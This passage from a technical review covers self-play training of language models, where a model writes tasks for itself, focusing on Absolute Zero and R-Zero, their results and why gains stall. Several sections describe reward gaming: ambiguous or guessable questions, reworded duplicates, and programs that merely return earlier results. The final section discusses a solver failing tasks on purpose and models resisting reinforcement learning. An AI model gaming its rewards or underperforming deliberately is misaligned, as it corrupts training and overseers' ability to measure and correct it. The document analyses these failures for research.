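For language models, the maker also needs a way to get the right answer to each question it invents. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, do this by running code. A single language model is both maker and solver. As maker, it writes a Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. As solver, it sees part of this record and must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples. The computer also runs code to check the solver's answers.

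A filter rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs in two runs. The last check can miss programs with random outputs. For example, a program that returns the result of a coin toss would pass it half the time.

The maker's reward is zero if the solver passes all of its attempts or none of them, and one minus the pass rate otherwise. The reward is therefore highest for tasks the solver passes only once, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, one pass gives a reward of 0.875 and four passes give 0.5. Very hard tasks often produce no passes, so the average reward for a task with a true pass rate p is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 26%. With 64 attempts, the average reward would be highest when p is about 6%.

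Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average score on coding and maths tests from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size, which had trained on tasks written by people. Larger models gained more. A model with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2, but a Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained 3.2.

Rewarding the maker accounted for only 1.4 of the 7 points gained by a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model. The model rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with the full method and to 45.4 when only the solver role was trained. Removing the step that showed the maker some of its earlier tasks and asked for different ones lowered the score by 3 points. A later method, in *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), doesn't train the maker.

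### R-Zero and answer keys set by vote

Most questions can't be settled by running a program. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, use the solver's own answers as the key. They start with two copies of one language model and repeat these steps:

1. Train the maker for five steps. For each maths question it writes, the solver gives ten answers, and the most common one becomes the key.
2. Have the maker write 8,000 questions, and keep those on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree with the key.
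3. Train the solver for 15 steps on these questions and keys.

If a share p̂ of the ten answers agree with the key, the maker's reward is

1 − 2|p̂ − ½|,

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when exactly half of the answers agree. Like the p(1 − p) rule, it favours the middle, but p̂ measures agreement among the solver's answers, whether or not they are correct.

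The table shows average maths test scores for three sizes of Qwen3. Each figure in brackets is the share of the solver's keys that matched the answers of Gemini, a stronger language model.

| Round | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 |
| 1 | 27.4 (71%) | 39.2 (69%) | 48.1 (71%) |
| 2 | 27.2 (53%) | 39.2 (55%) | 48.4 (56%) |
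| 3 | 25.1 (51%) | 37.0 (52%) | 49.1 (49%) |
| 4 | 25.2 (44%) | 38.3 (45%) | 46.5 (42%) |

Nearly all the gain came in the first round. The largest model gained 5.5 points in that round and one more point over the next two, then lost 2.6. Its best score was about the same as the 49.0 it reached when trained directly on labelled problems. Training with R-Zero first and then on the labelled problems produced a score of 51.3, so the loop can help even when labelled data is available.

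The answer keys got worse because the questions got harder. A solver saved after the first round answered 59% of that round's questions correctly but only 47% of the third round's. When GPT-4o judged a smaller sample, the keys were 79%, 69% and 63% accurate over the first three rounds. Accuracy fell under both judges, though their figures differed. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) found a similar decline using answers that people had verified. In its version of the loop without added guidance, key accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth.

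Any wrong answer key that passes R-Zero's filter matches at least three of the solver's ten answers. It is therefore also an active label, the more harmful kind in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the gains stop

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong keys are the main cause of the decline, because the smallest model peaked when its keys were 71% accurate, while the largest kept improving until its keys were down to 49%. This evidence is weaker if each figure describes the questions used in that round. In that case, the smallest model got worse after training on keys that were 53% accurate and the largest after training on keys that were 42% accurate, so the models still differ in how much error they tolerate, but by less.

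R-Zero also suggests model collapse as an explanation, in which a model that trains on its own output loses variety and amplifies its own biases. When a single model played both roles in R-Zero, the answer keys were only 63% accurate in the first round and 33% in the third, and the score peaked after one round. The paper suggests that a model may be overconfident about questions it wrote itself. The result fits either explanation, because the keys became less accurate and the maker was less independent.

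Stronger evidence that wrong answer keys are only part of the problem comes from formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every step of a proof. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) argues that loops in which one model writes problems for another level off in long runs because the problem writer learns to produce artificially complicated problems, which raise its reward without helping the solver. Lean doesn't prevent this because it checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the problem was worth solving.

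Other accounts, such as *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), blame tasks that drift towards the trivial or the unsolvable. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (September 2026) noted that there was still no unified explanation.

### How a maker can earn reward without useful tasks

Ambiguous questions easily produce disagreement among the solver's answers. Suppose the maker generates a question about how many packs of pens a teacher should buy to get exactly 48, if packs hold six or eight pens. Six, seven and eight packs are all possible. If half of the solver's answers are "eight", the question earns R-Zero's full reward. The answer key becomes "eight", and training teaches the solver to avoid the other two valid answers.

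A question on which the solver can only guess also earns a high reward. If the solver guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, its ten answers split evenly about a quarter of the time, and the maker's average reward is 0.75 before any repetition penalty. A hard question that the solver actually solves half the time earns about the same. The guessed question passes the filter 89% of the time, but its answer key is right only half the time. Training then makes the solver more confident in whichever answer won the vote. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) makes the related criticism that R-Zero's reward measures only how confused the solver is. In that paper's setting, a confusing question may not help the solver learn to use tools.

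The maker can also repeat itself. R-Zero groups questions in a batch by shared wording and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch. In a batch of 128, 32 near-identical questions would lose 0.25 each. If the maker rewords them enough to count as different, each loses less than 0.01, although they still test the same skill. The penalty also doesn't compare questions across rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) calls this a diversity illusion, in which the questions look varied but increasingly rely on the same underlying patterns.

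Running code doesn't prevent such shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues tried to make tasks harder by requiring new programs to build on earlier ones. The task-generating model often wrote a program that simply returned the earlier program's result, which met the requirement without making the task harder.

How often each of these happens is mostly unknown. Huang and colleagues found that between 29% and 58% of keys differed from Gemini's answers, depending on the round and the size of the model, but they didn't count how many of those questions were ambiguous. They did measure the effect of their safeguards. Without the repetition penalty, the 4-billion-parameter model's maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8. Without the filter on agreement, it fell to 47.4, and the score on general reasoning tests fell from 31.2 to 26.7.

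### Remedies for stalled loops

Most remedies either control which tasks enter training or base the reward on something other than the solver's own assessment. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, one systematic study found that loops collapse by default if either safeguard fails.

*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* adds both to theorem proving. Lean checks the proofs, and the language model takes a third role, as a guide that scores each new problem. A problem scores well if it is natural and relevant to a target theorem the solver hasn't yet proved. In under 80 rounds, this method passed the level where the best ordinary reinforcement learning would have stopped improving. After 200 rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than a 671-billion-parameter model that had four attempts at each. The guide is still a language model, so a maker might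 eventually learn to write useless problems that get high scores.

*J-Zero* (2026) uses a third model to judge open-ended answers. The model that makes the tasks gets a higher reward when the solver's answers score poorly. This again rewards impossible tasks, so the reward also has terms for valid and varied tasks. The trainer then picks tasks on which the judge's scores differ between answers. This keeps many impossible tasks out of the solver's training, since all the answers to them should score poorly. But only the other terms in the task maker's reward discourage it from making them.

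Evidence is mixed on whether diversity terms help. *R-Diverse*, which varies both the skills tested and the questions from round to round, kept improving for five rounds, whereas R-Zero usually levelled off or declined after three. Zhao and colleagues tried two diversity rewards in Absolute Zero and saw no significant difference, possibly because the model writing the tasks was already shown earlier tasks and told to write different ones.

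A small amount of human data also helps. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the maker a few labelled examples and mixes human questions into the solver's training. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method scored 3 points higher than R-Zero. A maker could also write questions from outside documents that contain the answers. The answer key then wouldn't depend on a vote, though the maker could still misread the document.

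*Learning What to Practice* instead keeps a memory of the causes of the solver's errors and uses it to guide new questions. On the same fifth-round questions, the memory raised key accuracy from 65% to 72%. The average maths score peaked at 72.3% in round five, compared with a peak of 69.5% in round three without the memory. It then fell to 71.4% by round seven, so the memory delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

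### Whether the solver's failures are honest

All these loops rely on the solver failing only when it can't do the task. A solver that could pass but didn't would get the same score as a weaker model. In PAIRED, a learner that failed easy mazes on purpose would keep the regret on them high, so the maker would go on building them. In R-Zero, the solver's answers also determine the answer key, so dishonest answers could affect both which questions are chosen and which answers count as correct.

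Ordinary training discourages deliberate failure, because the solver loses reward when it fails a task it could pass. In April 2026, researchers reported on language models' resistance to reinforcement learning, but they studied models that they had trained to resist it.
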